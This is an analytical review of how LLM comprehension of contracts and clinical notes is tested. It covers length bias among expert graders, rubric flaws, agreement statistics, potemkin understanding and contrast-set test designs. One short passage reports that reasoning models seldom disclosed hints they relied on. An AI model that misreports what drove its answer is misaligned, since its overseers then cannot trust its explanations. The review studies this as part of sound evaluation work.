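A model may also write a short answer when it could have written a longer one. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, tested how length affects scores by asking two models for concise, normal and detailed answers. Scores rose by about 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1, for every 1,000 extra characters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's median answer grew from about 500 characters to 1,900, which at that rate would add about 0.08. All ten models in the study scored between 0.18 and 0.45 on real laboratory reports, so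 brevity can account for only a small part of what they missed. Extra length seems to help mainly when it adds relevant points. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, but a model whose answers were more than twice as long as another's did no better on average.

A rubric can also penalise a model for omitting something the prompt didn't request. On the laboratory reports, Zhao and colleagues' models earned 77% of the points for identifying relevant information but only 16.5% for matching it to evidence. To earn the evidence points, an answer had to name a supporting source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the prompt asked only for an interpretation of the case. The models earned 37% for applying the evidence, so they sometimes used a rule without citing it. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding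 and Enrichment* (2026) lists unrequested requirements as a fault in rubrics, along with assuming a jurisdiction that the prompt doesn't mention. The second fault may have affected the contract clauses, because Narayanan and Singh did not tie their study to one legal system and told the models to return only the clause, which left no room for a question about which country's law should apply.

The same issue makes the gap between format and reasoning in the five clinical cases harder to interpret. The prompts specified the format, such as a table or a ranked list of diagnoses. The reasoning criteria came from the clinicians' ideal answers, and the models had to work out which inferences to include.

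*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tested 16 models on 223 workplace tasks that don't name the underlying problem. In one task, the models had to write a performance improvement plan for an engineer who had previously sued an employer and was the only person responsible for three critical systems. The expected answer was a plan that would hold up in a lawsuit, with objective goals the engineer could meet alone. Every leading model wrote a conventional plan with collaborative, subjective goals.

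The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, met all the core criteria on only 27.9% of tasks. Each task generally had five core criteria, and failing any one meant a score of zero, so this figure may make the model look worse than it is. A model that met each criterion 77.5% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all five on 28% of tasks. Models that failed the core criteria still met about half of the other criteria, so a draft could be thorough and still miss the main problem.

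Different controls would help to identify why a draft lacks something:

| Possible reason | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear instruction | Give experts the same prompt | Experts leave the point out too |
| Length | Ask for short and long versions | The point appears in the long version |
| Unstated criterion | Request the point explicitly | The point appears when requested |
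| Withholding | Change who is asking | The point appears for some users only |
| Form-matching | Change the decisive fact in the source | The draft stays the same |

Gringras used the fourth control and found that Claude Opus gave a schedule for coming off an anxiety drug in all five answers to a psychiatrist but in none of the five to a patient. The model could produce a schedule, so ignorance alone does not explain why it left one out for the patient.

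The third control has to be used with the first. If a model makes an inference only when asked, but experts include it without being asked, the model has the knowledge but has not recognised what the document is for. If the experts also leave it out, the criterion was probably unreasonable. Maloo reports that models can explain the relevant concepts when asked directly. Ismail and colleagues, Narayanan and Singh, and Xu and colleagues used none of the five controls. Zhao and colleagues varied the length but did not test physicians.

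## What expert graders measure

A summary or a redrafted clause has no single correct version, so researchers usually ask experts to grade it. For the five clinical cases, the graders were clinicians using rubrics. A lawyer who understands a contract should be able to tell a correct reading of it from a well-written mistake. But the grade also depends on which answers the lawyer sees, the instructions, how the lawyer scores the answers and how researchers combine the scores. At each step, features such as length, tidy structure, fluent wording and a confident tone can raise the grade of an answer that misreads the document.

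Two invented answers concern the liability cap whose exception for "the supply of the Services" leaves the supplier with very little protection. The first spends a page on the purpose of liability caps and the usual market terms, then concludes that the supplier owes at most twelve months' fees. The second is a single sentence pointing out that the exception defeats the cap. A grader who reads the clause will prefer the short answer, but one who compares only the answers may prefer the long one.

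### The answers that graders see

To measure how well experts grade, researchers need answers of known quality. For *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write intermediate, good and excellent answers to 30 legal tasks, such as redrafting an indemnification clause in a client's favour. Then 51 practising lawyers, with a median of 10 years' experience, graded the answers, giving 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise preferences (choices of the better of two answers).

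The prompts for the three levels contained the same task, formatting rules and document extracts. They differed only in a quality profile, which specified how good the model should be at analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance. These are nominally differences of substance, but telling a model to be excellent at precision doesn't guarantee that it reads the contract more accurately. The researchers did not plant legal errors in the weaker answers or remove decisive points from them. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience considered the differences realistic for junior lawyers' work. GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent answer to the good one in 69 of 100 pairs.

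The most consistent difference was length, with the higher-level answer longer in 99.3% of the pairs. The table shows length alongside GPT-5.4's average scores on rubrics that legal experts wrote for the tasks. The deductions are for faults such as invented or irrelevant material.

| Level | Length (intermediate = 1) | Points earned | Points deducted | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 1 | 9.4 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
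| Good | 1.41 | 9.9 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| Excellent | 1.99 | 10.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

The excellent answers were twice as long as the intermediate ones but earned only 10% more points, and they lost more in deductions. On individual rubric criteria, the lawyers gave answers from different levels the same points in about three-quarters of comparisons. So the levels probably differed in substance, but much less than in length. The rubrics may have missed some of the difference, such as more careful treatment of an ambiguous clause.

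The study can show only a limited amount about comprehension, because the same model wrote every answer to a task from the same extracts and could have misread a clause in the same way at all three levels. Lawyers who ranked the levels correctly must have noticed some difference between them, but the difference could have been fuller analysis or just length, and the lawyers might still have missed a misreading.

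*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) compared answers written by law professors and AI systems. Sixteen contract-law professors from 14 US law schools answered questions that first-year students might ask after class, spending no more than about three minutes on each and avoiding research. In August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that could consult the course textbook, answered the same questions. The researchers gave both systems a target of about 90 words, the average length of the professors' sample answers, which should have prevented very large differences in length. However, the professors would probably have written better answers with more time.

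In clinical comparisons, chatbots' and physicians' answers have often differed greatly in length. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes a study in which health professionals preferred a chatbot's answers to physicians' answers in 78.6% of evaluations, but the chatbot's answers were much longer. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a comparison of advice on medicines, the median answer was 186 words for the chatbot and 77 for the physicians. Evaluators recognised at least 98.6% of the chatbot's answers, so hiding who wrote each answer did little. The physicians still did better in that study, either because graders don't always favour longer answers or because they marked the chatbot down once they recognised it.

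### What the instructions ask for

Salinas and colleagues asked the professors which of two anonymous answers they would rather give to a student. The professors were to consider clarity, legal accuracy and usefulness for teaching, but ultimately to rely on their overall judgement. This is a sensible question about tutoring, but it doesn't measure accuracy alone, because a clearer answer can win despite a small legal mistake. According to the instructions, a choice took about 45 seconds in trial runs, which leaves little time to look anything up.

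The professors could separately flag any answer that would hinder a student's learning. They flagged 3.5% of the models' answers and 12.1% of their colleagues' answers, and rates for individual professors ranged from 1% to 40%. The flags are better evidence about substance than the preferences, because a professor could flag an answer and still prefer it to a worse one. But professors can only flag mistakes they notice, and they may also flag an answer for being unhelpfully brief.

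Asking graders to rate accuracy and style separately may keep one rating from influencing the other. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study in which health professionals rated replies to patients by GPT-3.5, a very old model, and by doctors. They rated the model's replies higher for empathy and readability, but found no significant difference in accuracy or relevance. The study had only ten replies from each, so it could have missed a real difference in accuracy.

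Yang and colleagues told their lawyers that they could skim or search the source documents, some of which ran to over 100 pages. The lawyers took a median of 1.9 minutes to state a preference and 4.7 minutes to give a rubric score. In half of the pairs, one answer was at least 595 words longer than the other, and most people would need more than 1.9 minutes to read the extra words alone. Each lawyer saw the same three answers in three pairings, so the later choices required less reading. Even so, the lawyers can't have had much time to check the answers against the documents.

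### Preferences and rubrics

The lawyers' pooled preferences closely reproduced the intended order of the three levels, with an average rank correlation of 0.908, where 1 means the intended order and 0 means no relation to it. The correlation for rubric scores was only 0.150. The gap between the two methods was much smaller for individual judgements. A single preference matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, and a comparison of two rubric scores matched it 54.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

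Most of the difference between 0.908 and 66.9% comes from pooling. There were about 17 preferences for each pair of levels on each task. If each lawyer independently has a 66.9% chance of choosing the higher level, a majority of 17 will choose it about 93% of the time. Pooling turns any small shared tendency into a clear ranking, so a mild preference for longer answers would have produced the same result.

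To measure how length affected the lawyers' choices, Yang and colleagues brought back 12 of them for 300 further comparisons. They kept the excellent answer from each original pair and had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer than the excellent answer by about as much as it had been shorter. The lawyers had chosen the excellent answer in 70.3% of the original comparisons, but chose it in only 43.7% of the new ones.

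A simple model splits the original advantage into a part due to length, *L*, and a part due to everything else, *Q*. Reversing the lengths changes the sign of *L* only:

before: 50 + *Q* + *L* = 70.3

after: 50 + *Q* − *L* = 43.7

Subtracting the equations gives *L* = 13.3 percentage points, and adding them gives *Q* = 7.0. Length therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the 20.3-point advantage. The 95% confidence interval for *Q* runs from 0.7 to 13.2, so the advantage from everything else may be very small.

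Always picking the longer answer would have matched the intended order 99.3% of the time, but the lawyers did not do this. The model also doesn't prove that they were biased towards length, because a longer answer can contain more useful analysis, and the rewritten answers may have been better as well as longer. To separate the effects of length and quality, the researchers would have needed to add words without adding legal points.

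Only seven lawyers had at least 20 years' experience, and they chose the higher level 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The senior lawyers may have been less impressed by length, or they may have read less carefully.

Polish affects graders less when a rubric lists particular points to look for. A rubric can also hide real differences, since two answers that both mention a risk get the same point even if one explains it much better. If a long answer and a short one both make the required points, a rubric that scores them equally may be working as it should, although Yang and colleagues take the low correlation as a weakness of these rubrics. Polish can still affect rubric scores. Research on essay marking has found halo effects, in which a grader's overall impression influences the marks for individual criteria.

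In most cases, model graders followed the intended order more closely than the lawyers did. When Claude Opus 4.8 had a preference, it chose the higher level 89% of the time. This is weak evidence that it judges legal work better than the lawyers, because a program that counted words would have reached 99%.

### What the professors' style test explained

In Salinas and colleagues' study, the models won 75.3% of their comparisons with professors. The study's 2,918 comparisons also included some between the two models. All 16 professors preferred the models overall, though one did so only 56% of the time.

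The researchers then tested whether style could explain the result. They used a program to measure seven features of each answer from its words and grammar: length, organisation, nuance, references to legal authority, confidence, readability and teaching devices such as questions. They used the differences between two answers in a statistical model to predict which one a professor would choose. Length was the strongest predictor. Other things equal, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other had about 1.9 times the odds of being chosen, or a 65% chance instead of 50%. Answers with higher readability scores or more teaching devices were chosen less often.

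The models won more often than these seven features predicted, and Salinas and colleagues conclude that the quality of the content probably explains part of the models' advantage. That is plausible, but the unexplained part includes the effects of everything the seven features missed, such as a well-chosen example or a direct opening sentence, as well as better legal content. The seven features don't fully explain the advantage, but other features of style could still explain the rest.

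The study is also limited evidence of how well models read documents, because the professors' questions did not include any. Many concerned well-known cases in the textbook. The hypothetical questions came closer to testing this, since they changed the facts. In one, a roofing contractor loads its trucks for a job and then diverts them to a richer client. Gemini won 74% of comparisons on hypotheticals and 77% on questions about cases and statutes, so its advantage did not depend on reciting textbook material. But a preference shows only that one answer seemed better than another, and both could have been wrong.

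### Where the rubric is silent

Detailed marking rules can make experts agree, but only on the points that the rules cover. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three Thai bar examiners marked the same 15 exam answers out of 10. They used official rules that base the mark on both the correctness of the conclusion and the quality of the reasoning. A correct conclusion earns 0–1 if the reasoning is unusable and 7–8 if it is good. A wrong conclusion with good reasoning earns 2–4.

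The examiners disagreed sharply about three answers to a question on whether a company had to pay a supplier. All three reached the right conclusion but cited only the general rule in section 1023, not the decisive good-faith exception in section 1023/1. The marking rules did not specify how many marks to deduct for this omission.

| | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
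|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Second answer | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Third answer | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

On the other 12 answers, the examiners' agreement was 0.73 by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement among the three leading models in the table was 0.79. Adding the three disputed answers lowered the examiners' agreement to 0.36 and the models' to 0.77. All three models mentioned the missing section in their comments but penalised it less than examiner A did.

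Form-matching is hard to detect in the disputed answers. A student could have guessed the right conclusion from the general type of case, or understood the role of good faith but forgotten the section number. The strict examiner penalises both students, while the lenient examiners reward both. To tell the students apart, an examiner would have to look for the reasoning behind the exception, whether or not the answer cites the section number.

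Some model graders went further and based their scores almost entirely on the conclusion. GPT-5.4 Mini gave the three answers scores between 7.5 and 8, even though it described their reasoning as wrong or incomplete in its comments. Such a grader would give a very high score to a form-matching answer that happened to reach the right conclusion.

### Splitting an answer into points

Breaking an answer into separate claims can also reduce the influence of polished writing. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (Enguehard, Van Ermengem et al., 2025) uses a language model to split answers about contracts into "Legal Data Points". A lawyer or a model then marks each point as correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and adds any important point that is missing.

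Their example is an answer about payment terms that makes two correct points and one irrelevant point, but omits that the supplier may suspend its services if the customer pays late. It scores 2 ÷ (2 + 0) = 100% for correctness, because nothing in it is false. Its recall is 2 ÷ (2 + 1) = 67%, because of the omission. A single overall grade could hide this difference.

Two lawyers agreed on correctness 77% of the time when they used a five-point scale, and 88% of the time when answers were split into separate claims. Most of the answers were fully correct, so chance could account for much of this agreement. For example, two reviewers who each passed 90% of answers at random would agree on 82%. Agreement on relevance, which includes omissions, rose only from 53% to 54%. Splitting an answer makes its claims easier to check against the contract, but lawyers still have to decide what a complete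 answer needs.

Grading an answer point by point can also miss how the points fit together. "The contract caps liability at twelve months' fees" and "there is an exception for supplying the services" are both correct points about the invented contract. An answer containing only these two would score 100% for correctness without explaining that the exception defeats the cap. A reviewer would have to add that conclusion as a missing point, which takes the same understanding of the clause as writing a good answer.

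Enguehard and colleagues also asked four lawyers how they review each other's work. One described checking each citation, searching the contract for keywords to find anything the answer had missed, and then scrolling through the whole document. Checking the citations should catch a misquoted clause. A keyword search can miss an exception or a definition that uses different words, so the reviewer has to find those while scrolling.

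### Combining scores when experts disagree

Researchers usually average experts' scores or take the majority view. This works if the experts disagree because of random mistakes, but it discards information if they hold different defensible views. In the Thai study, the average is closer to the lenient reading because two of the three examiners took it. A researcher who chose a model grader by its agreement with that average would tend to reject strict graders. Of the 26 models that Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested as graders, 22 gave the disputed answers an average of at least 5. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the strict examiner, and it was inconsistent, giving one of the three answers 5.5.

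In *LegalBench2*, Guha treats disagreement among lawyers about quality as part of legal work. Because quality is a matter of degree and experts can reasonably differ about it, the benchmark collects pairwise preferences from several lawyers on tasks such as litigation and civil legal aid. Guha proposes ranking models separately for each lawyer. A lawyer who insists on citing the decisive exception could then see which models cite it, even if most colleagues care less about it.

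Separate rankings preserve disagreement but don't explain it. The project's website, LegalBench V2, gives two example summaries of a court ruling. One buries the main holding under procedural history, uses unexplained Latin and omits the limits the court placed on its reasoning. The other starts with the holding, uses plain English and includes a key limit. Most litigators would presumably prefer the second summary, but their preference wouldn't show whether they had noticed the missing limits or just disliked the Latin. Edits that change only one of these features could show which one affected their choice.

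### Agreement is not validity

A grading method is reliable if different graders give the same judgement, and valid if the judgement measures what it should. High agreement shows only reliability. Two graders who always choose the longer answer will agree on every pair of answers, with a kappa of 1, even if the longer answer always misreads the contract.

Salinas and colleagues argue that the professors shared a professional standard, because they agreed more often than a calculated minimum. This comparison is uninformative because, by the published formulas, no panel can fall below the minimum, and even an evenly divided panel exceeds it. For a given pair of answers, the minimum is |1 − 2*p*|, where *p* is the share of professors who chose the model's answer. If four professors split two against two, the minimum is |1 − 2 × 0.5| = 0. But two of the six possible pairs of professors agree,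 so the observed agreement is 33%.

If each professor independently chose Gemini's answer 75.9% of the time, its overall rate, two professors would agree in 0.759² + 0.241² = 63% of cases. That is a better baseline for the observed agreement, which was about 65% on hypotheticals and on legal doctrine, 68% on cases and statutes, and 77% on policy questions. Only the policy questions show much agreement beyond the general preference for Gemini.

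The result was similar for the lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study. Two lawyers agreed in 55.3% of cases, close to the 55.7% expected if each independently chose the higher level 66.9% of the time. They mostly saw different versions of the answers, so this doesn't measure agreement about particular texts. But it suggests that they shared little beyond a mild tendency to choose the higher level, which was nearly always the longer answer.

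Even strong agreement among the professors on the policy questions wouldn't show whether they had recognised the same legal insight or liked the same style of explanation. Experts train in the same schools and read the same kinds of documents, so they are likely to share expectations about what good work looks like. Those expectations are usually useful, just as standard wording is usually a good guide to a clause's effect, but they can also lead experts to favour a polished answer that is wrong.

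### Catching errors in fluent drafts

A more direct test of expert review is to plant known errors in fluent drafts and count how many the experts catch. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues that did this with AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the factual errors and a similar share of the omissions. But in Fox and colleagues' own tests, model graders did much worse on omissions than on added or altered facts.

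Doctors have done better when their only task was to find errors. In Iwase and colleagues' test, two doctors each found most of the errors planted in clinical notes. The texts were different, so the instructions may not explain the whole gap. But a physician reviewing a draft reply has to decide whether to send it, and a fluent draft gives little reason to suspect a particular sentence.

Human review can also work well. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often makes a sentence look odd, so some of these errors were probably easier to spot than a language model's mistakes, which are more likely to read naturally.

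There is no comparable catch rate for lawyers. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) explains why some legal errors are easier to catch than others. A lawyer can look up a citation to check that the case exists and supports the point, but nothing in a draft shows that it has left out a binding decision, so the lawyer has to repeat the research to find the omission.

Even errors that are easy to check reach the courts. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found over 1,000 filings that contained fabricated citations. We can't tell from this count how often lawyers catch fabricated citations, because some people file without a lawyer and nobody knows how many fabrications lawyers removed before filing. Checking whether a case exists also takes no legal interpretation, so a lawyer's success at it would be poor evidence of how often the same lawyer notices that a model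 has misread a real case.

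## Test designs that separate form-matching from comprehension

A person who passes a US bar exam has probably understood a good deal of law, but a language model that passes may not have. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, call a model's pass "impressive but uninformative", because examiners wrote the questions for people. An exam can cover only a small part of the law, so examiners assume that someone who passes can apply the same knowledge to other problems.

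A teacher who reads good exam answers infers that the student has mastered the subject. Grimmelmann and colleagues call this abduction, or inferring the most plausible cause of an observation. The inference was sound when people without that mastery rarely wrote good answers. Language models now write them too, and at least two of the three scholars have replaced take-home exams with supervised ones. A model could write such answers by form-matching, for example by learning which answer usually goes with which type of question.

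### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) turn this doubt into a formal argument in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. The title refers to Potemkin villages, façades that supposedly made empty places look inhabited.

Let *X* be the set of all statements and examples that bear on a concept such as the haiku, a poem with lines of five, seven and five syllables. An interpretation of the concept is a function *f* that marks each member of *X* as valid (1) or invalid (0), and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get both the definition and every haiku they write wrong, so a single question can expose the mistake.

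A keystone set *S* is a smallest set of questions that only a person with the correct interpretation can answer. If *F*ₕ is the set of interpretations that people hold, then

if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

A model has potemkin understanding if it answers every question in *S* correctly but its interpretation still differs from *f*\*. If every person who can explain what an exception to a liability cap does could also tell when an exception defeats the cap, asking for the explanation would be enough to test a person. But a model might explain exceptions perfectly and still call a cap effective when the exception covers nearly everything the supplier does.

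Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystone questions are valid tests for models if models can misunderstand a concept in exactly the ways that people can. This condition is stricter than necessary, because the questions would also work if models had only some of the human misunderstandings, or had different ones that the same questions exposed. They fail only if a model can misunderstand the concept and still answer all of them correctly. Even then, a model that gets 95% of one random sample of exam questions right should get about 95% of another right, but its score is no longer evidence of how well it will do on other kinds of task.

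To look for such cases, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, all now far behind the strongest. They defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers then asked it to classify examples, write an example under certain constraints, and edit a text so that it did or didn't fit the concept. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't rhyme.

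Two further tests compared the models' output with their own judgments of it. In the first, a model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged whether what it had written was an example. In the second, a model that had correctly answered an exam question wrote five related questions, answered them and graded its answers, along with versions of those answers in which it had deliberately introduced an error.

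| Test | Published rate | Doubled? | Actual share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | Yes | About 28% |
| Writing examples | 0.40 | No | 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | No | 40% |
| Judging its own examples | 0.22 | Yes | 11% |
| Grading its own answers | 0.62 | Yes | 31% |

Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the rates for yes-or-no tasks so that a rate of 1 would mean guessing. This can make the failures look more common than they were. A reader who takes the published classification rate of 0.55 for an error rate will think the models got most of the classifications wrong, when they got about 72% right. The published rates also make classifying look like the weakest of the first three skills, although it had the fewest errors. Raw error rates are hard to compare across tasks too, because a guesser gets half of the yes-or-no questions right but almost never writes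 a correct sonnet. Reporting both figures would have avoided the confusion.

A more serious weakness is that no people took the tests. The whole argument depends on the assumption that people who can define a concept can also use it, but students memorise definitions for exams and then fail to apply them. The researchers also tried a stricter keystone, which required a model to define the concept and classify several examples correctly. Models that passed it did only modestly better on further examples. This strengthens the evidence about the models, but people might show a similar gap.

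Some of the failures may also come from the tests. The psychology examples were Reddit posts labeled by the majority view of three psychologists, and those labels may have been debatable. Models disagreed with them 31% to 41% of the time, but failed at most 27% of the time when writing examples of the same biases. In game theory, some prompts for a symmetric game required every number in the payoff table to be different. Read literally, this is impossible, because two players who choose the same action in a symmetric game get the same payoff.

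Mancoridis and colleagues call the self-grading rate a lower bound, because the test misses a misunderstanding when a model wrongly accepts its own mistake. But not every disagreement indicates a misunderstanding, because the grading prompt required both the reasoning and the answer to be completely correct, and a strict grader could reject an adequate answer. The two self-checks also ranked the models differently. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted themselves most often about their own examples, but had two of the three lowest failure rates when they graded their own answers.

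The experiments are good evidence that these models could define a concept without being able to use it reliably, but they don't show that people never fail in the same way. In document review, a tester should ask a model to apply a clause to a case, because a correct explanation of that type of clause is weak evidence that the model can apply it.

### What each design rules out

Researchers tested models with small edits before today's chatbots existed. In 2020, Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets, in which the people who built a test make small changes to its items by hand, usually ones that change the correct answer, then check whether a model gets the original and edited versions right. For example, changing "a gripping film" to "a film that tries to be gripping" can turn a positive review into a negative one. The both-correct rate for clinical notes applies this idea to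 pairs. Mancoridis and colleagues also list CheckList, another 2020 framework for testing a model's behaviour.

Each design below rules out one way a model could get good results without comprehension. A good result is a high score, unless testers withhold the document, in which case it is a large drop in accuracy.

| Design | What a good result rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding the document | Answering from the question and the type of document alone | The model uses the document but misreads it |
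| Minimal pairs | Giving every document of a type the same answer | The model reacts to one word in the edited passage |
| Irrelevant edits | Changing the answer whenever the text changes | The model never changes its answer |
| Off-default documents | Always giving the usual answer | The model always gives the unusual answer |
| Follow-up questions on consequences | Choosing the right label without knowing its effect | The model guesses the usual consequence, which happens to be right |
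| Cited evidence | Answering without finding the relevant passage | The model misunderstands the passage, or looks for it after choosing an answer |

A model's quotation or explanation can be accurate without being what led the model to its answer. *Generative Gap Filling* cites an experiment by Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), who gave reasoning models hints and checked whether the models mentioned them. In most settings, when a model relied on a hint, it mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time. To find out whether a passage affected an answer, a tester has to change the passage and see whether the answer changes.

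The designs work best together. Suppose a customer paid a supplier £100,000 over the past year and has lost £300,000 because of poor service, with no fraud involved. The contract caps the supplier's liability at the past year's fees, with one exception. The tester asks how much the customer can claim and varies only the exception:

| Exception to the cap | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| "liability arising from fraud" | £100,000 |
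| "liability arising from the supply of the Services" | £300,000 |
| "claims about the work Supplier does under this contract" | £300,000 |
| "liability arising from fraud in the supply of the Services" | £100,000 |

A model that only recognises a liability cap answers £100,000 every time and gets two of the four right. A model that looks for the phrase "the supply of the Services" gets the first two versions right but misses the paraphrase and misreads the last version, so a test with only the first two would give it a perfect score. Random guessing between the two amounts would get all four right one time in 16, so a tester would need several contracts.

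Asking for an amount also tests whether the model can work out a clause's effect. A model might correctly label the second clause "cap with exception" and still miss that the customer can recover the whole loss. If the tester then removes the contract and the model still answers £100,000, that answer shows the model's default assumption about such contracts.

### Twenty unusual clauses

A score is evidence of comprehension to the extent that a form-matcher would be unlikely to get it. Imagine a test with 20 off-default clauses, each in full view. A pure form-matcher gives the usual answer almost every time and has a 5% chance of getting any one clause right. A competent reader has a 90% chance. If the clauses are independent of one another, the probability of getting exactly *k* of them right is

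P(*k*) = C(20, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)²⁰⁻ᵏ

where *p* is the chance of getting one clause right and C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* clauses from 20. For a competent reader and 18 correct answers, this is 190 × 0.9¹⁸ × 0.1², or about 28.5%.

| Correct answers | Competent reader | Pure form-matcher | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 28.5% | 6.5 × 10⁻²² | 4.4 × 10²⁰ |
| 12 | 0.036% | 2.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | 17 million |

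A score of 18 is what one would expect from the competent reader, and the form-matcher would essentially never get that many right. A score of 12 fits neither account, so the tester needs another explanation. A competent reader would get exactly 12 right only about once in 2,800 tests, and 12 or fewer about once in 2,400. The likelihood ratio still favours the competent reader by 17 million to one, but only because the form-matcher is an even worse explanation.

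A model that gets 12 of 20 clauses right might be reading some properly and falling back on the usual answer for the rest. If it had a 90% chance of being right on 13 clauses it read competently and a 5% chance on seven where it form-matched, it would get about 12 right. It might also be a mediocre reader with a 60% chance on every clause, who would get exactly 12 right in 18% of tests. If the questions are yes-or-no, it could be guessing, which would produce exactly 12 correct answers 12% of the time. Testing the same clauses again in different words could separate these explanations. A model that form-matches on seven clauses should mostly fail on those seven again, while a guesser's mistakes should fall on different clauses.

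A score of 12 out of 20 happens to be close to the models' accuracy on off-default terms in the masked-term experiments. The 90% benchmark doesn't apply to those experiments because nobody could see the masked clause.

A high score is also inconclusive. Every clause in this test is unusual, so a model that always assumed an unusual meaning would get about 18 right too. The tester therefore needs a matching set of 20 ordinary clauses.

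Another assumption to check is that errors on different clauses are independent. If ten of the clauses come from the same template, one misunderstanding could cause errors on all ten, and a score of 12 would be much less surprising for a competent reader. Choosing clauses from different contracts and drafters reduces this problem.

### Whether legal meaning has a right answer

Marking any of these tests requires knowing the correct answers, but Grimmelmann and colleagues argue that there is "no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning". If there were one, they point out, nobody would need to interpret the law. Researchers can only measure how closely a model's readings match other measures of meaning, such as dictionaries, surveys and judges' opinions, and these can conflict. In surveys by the legal scholar Kevin Tobia, judges working without dictionaries or searchable collections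 of texts came closer to ordinary people's understanding than those tools did.

Comparing a model's rulings with court decisions doesn't separate form-matching from comprehension either. The appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky suggested giving a model the briefs from a few hundred cases and checking its rulings against the judges'. Grimmelmann and colleagues reply that reaching the same result as a court is different from reasoning. Nobody would let a dog decide cases, they write, even if it reliably predicted the winner by choosing between labelled bowls. A form-matcher could do well on Unikowsky's test because most cases of a given type come out the same way.

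In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman reply that a hidden contract term has a known answer because the parties wrote it down. This is a good reply about the term's wording, but a weaker one about its meaning.

Arbel and Hoffman knew the exact wording of the hidden clause in Bottles, the supply contract in their study, but still had to interpret it. Besides mentioning orders and forecasts, the clause lists three events: the stock becomes obsolete, the manufacturer has held it for over three months, or the contract ends. One of the four answers was that the buyer must pay because it gave a forecast, and another was that it must pay because the manufacturer had held the bottles for a long time. Arbel and Hoffman accepted only the first, though they call the second tempting and the clause's grammar awkward. On a natural reading, the clause requires both a forecast and one of the listed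 events, so a lawyer who could see it might defend either answer.

Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge other limits. Their method fits best where the parties agreed on something but didn't write it down. It helps little with points the parties disagreed on or deliberately left open, or with cases where a court has to decide what is fair. They add that the gaps that reach court may disproportionately be ones that nobody foresaw or that the parties chose not to resolve.

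A test of comprehension can avoid much of this dispute by using passages whose effect no competent reader would contest. For example, changing "in thousands" to "in millions" makes every figure in a table 1,000 times larger. Grimmelmann and colleagues themselves distinguish questions with well-defined answers from the interpretation of ambiguous or contested terms, and they direct their objection at the second kind. However, a model could pass on every clear passage and still handle contested ones badly, and clients often hire lawyers because a passage is contested.

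### When the answer key follows the form

In *Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Post-Discharge Clinical Action Extraction*, Dalmia, Mantravadi and Desikan (2026) found that many apparent model errors came from the conventions behind the labels. They tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, on CLIP, a set of hospital discharge notes in which experts had marked what needed to happen after the patient went home. The models first classified each sentence by whether it called for any action, then sorted the actions into seven categories, such as appointments, medication and laboratory tests.

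Older BERT-based models trained on CLIP's labels did better than GPT-5.2 at both steps. The best had an F1 of 0.866 for spotting sentences that called for action, compared with 0.813 for GPT-5.2, and an average F1 of 0.668 across the seven categories, compared with 0.570. Dalmia and colleagues nevertheless conclude that GPT-5.2 did better at the first step. They appear to have compared GPT-5.2's average over two classes, actionable and not actionable, with the older model's average over seven categories.

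One of CLIP's conventions was to label every sentence under the headings for discharge or follow-up instructions as an instruction to the patient. A sentence there that told a patient to stop taking Lasix, a diuretic, often had only that label, so a model that correctly labelled it as a medication change as well was scored as making an error. Because the label was based on the sentence's position rather than its function, the test rewarded form-matching and penalised comprehension.

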